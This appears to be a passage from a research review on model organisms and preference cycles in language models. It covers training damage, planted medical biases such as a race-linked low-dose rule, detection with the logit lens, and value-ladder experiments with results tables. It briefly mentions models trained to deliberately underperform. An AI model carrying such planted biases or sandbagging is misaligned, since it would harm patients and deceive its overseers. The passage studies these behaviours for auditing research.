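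The training may also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking that a model organism keeps its general abilities and still writes and reasons like the original model. They applied these checks to 80 of the models from Pando. The models' score for conversation was 85.7% of the original model's, and their score for natural-looking reasoning was 46.7%. Both scores recovered significantly when the researchers planted the same rules with DPO.

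Planted traits are sometimes easier to detect in models whose other abilities are less damaged. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, those with more general knowledge had traits that were easier to detect with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words (correlation 0.76). Wang, Bau and Wallace planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as choosing a low dose whenever the patient is Asian. A similar tool recovered more about this bias from models that kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias from models that kept more of their conversational ability. The relationship therefore depends on the trait, and the evidence is only correlational.

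They recommend DPO over training on examples of the desired answer, and advise against mixing in general conversations, which made the models' reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their other remedy is to move the trained model partway back toward the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) · original weights + *q* · trained weights.

One model's age bias was about as frequent at *q* = 0.8 as in the fully trained model. It fell below the required level only at *q* = 0.6 or less. Moving toward the original model also restored much of the trained model's lost medical accuracy.

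Training a model organism can damage its preferences, which is the most worrying kind of damage for research on preference cycles. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, published in June 2026, compared many model organisms, including some from AuditBench, with the models they came from. Almost all had lost preference coherence, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how decisively a model's choices follow a fitted set of values. The score does not count cycles, and it might also fall because a model has become more indifferent. But the result raises the possibility that an experimenter could plant two criteria, find a cycle, and attribute it to the criteria when it was caused by damage from the training.

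Some readers disputed how bad the damage was. A developer of AuditBench replied that the models with broken reasoning came from a secondary set, trained in a format without reasoning, and that the main results used other models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence was weak but conceded that the coherence measure might reflect something real. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has since applied the same measure to models trained to deliberately underperform, and reports a favorable trade-off between coherence and the strength of the planted behavior.

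An experimenter can guard against this problem by training a control model on the same amount of similar data with only one criterion. If the control cycles as often as the model trained with two criteria, the cycles are not evidence of a second criterion. Testing the original model as well would show whether it cycled before this training.

### Value ladders

Experimenters can avoid training damage by controlling the options instead of the model. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built value ladders, which are sets of seven statements in which one property steadily improves. In an example from the paper's slides, a person spends ten minutes feeling a faint flicker of contentment at the lowest step, being happy at the middle step, and feeling happier than ever before at the highest.

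Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and human reviewers flagged 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then compared and ranked the steps and checked for any that did not clearly improve the property. This left 100 of the 146 ladders. The correct order is therefore known in the sense that the designers intended it and a capable model's ranking matched it.

When the tested models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 statements from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times, half of them with the options reversed. A model should choose a better step over the same outside statement at least as often as it chooses a worse step. Across 16 model configurations, the choice rate held steady or rose at every step in only 59.5% of cases. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between steps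 of the happiness ladder and saving an alligator from death, the rate at which it chose the ladder fell at two of the six steps up.

This standard is demanding, because one fall among six steps is enough to fail. If each step had the same independent chance of a fall, a chance of about 8% would produce the average result. The table shows some of the configurations:

| Model | Correct within ladders | Rate never falls | Significant trend |
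|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, with reasoning | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

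A model can score high in the third column without weighing the steps well. If it chose the ladder's statement at every step, its rate would never fall. Opus 4.6 has the best score with reasoning, but its choice rates were notably flat, and 42% of its comparisons showed no significant trend. The base model's very low score may exaggerate its inconsistency, because Ajayi and colleagues read its choice rates directly from its probabilities, so even a tiny fall counted as a failure.

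Noise could also cause falls. If a model's true rate rose from 50% at one step to 55% at the next, and its 20 answers at each step were independent, the observed rate would still fall about 32% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable, which should reduce this problem, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

Only some falls are preference cycles, though the slides describe a fall as one. Let X be the outside statement, and suppose a model prefers step 4 to step 3. If the model picks step 3 over X 70% of the time and step 4 over X only 40% of the time, it prefers 4 to 3, 3 to X, and X to 4, which is a cycle. If the rates are 90% and 80%, there is no cycle. Any real fall violates strong stochastic transitivity, but only a fall from above 50% to below it violates weak stochastic transitivity. The share of cases with at least one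 fall, 40.5%, therefore overstates how often the models' preferences cycle.

Even a real cycle would not show that a model has several criteria, because different details of the wording may influence each comparison. Ajayi and colleagues found the most failures in subjects such as religion and personal freedom, and the fewest in questions about saving lives and species. They suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. Several value systems could produce this pattern, or the steps of the ladders could be less clearly ordered in contested subjects, despite the screening.

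Ladders are more useful for checking whether a counting method finds too many criteria. Only one property is supposed to change within a ladder, and the models' choices nearly always follow its order. A method that finds three criteria behind a model's choices among the seven steps is probably picking up noise or wording. An experimenter could make the test harder by combining two ladders, such as the intensity of happiness and the number of people who feel it, to get 49 options that differ in two known properties. If a method needed five criteria to explain those choices, the three extra criteria would need justification.
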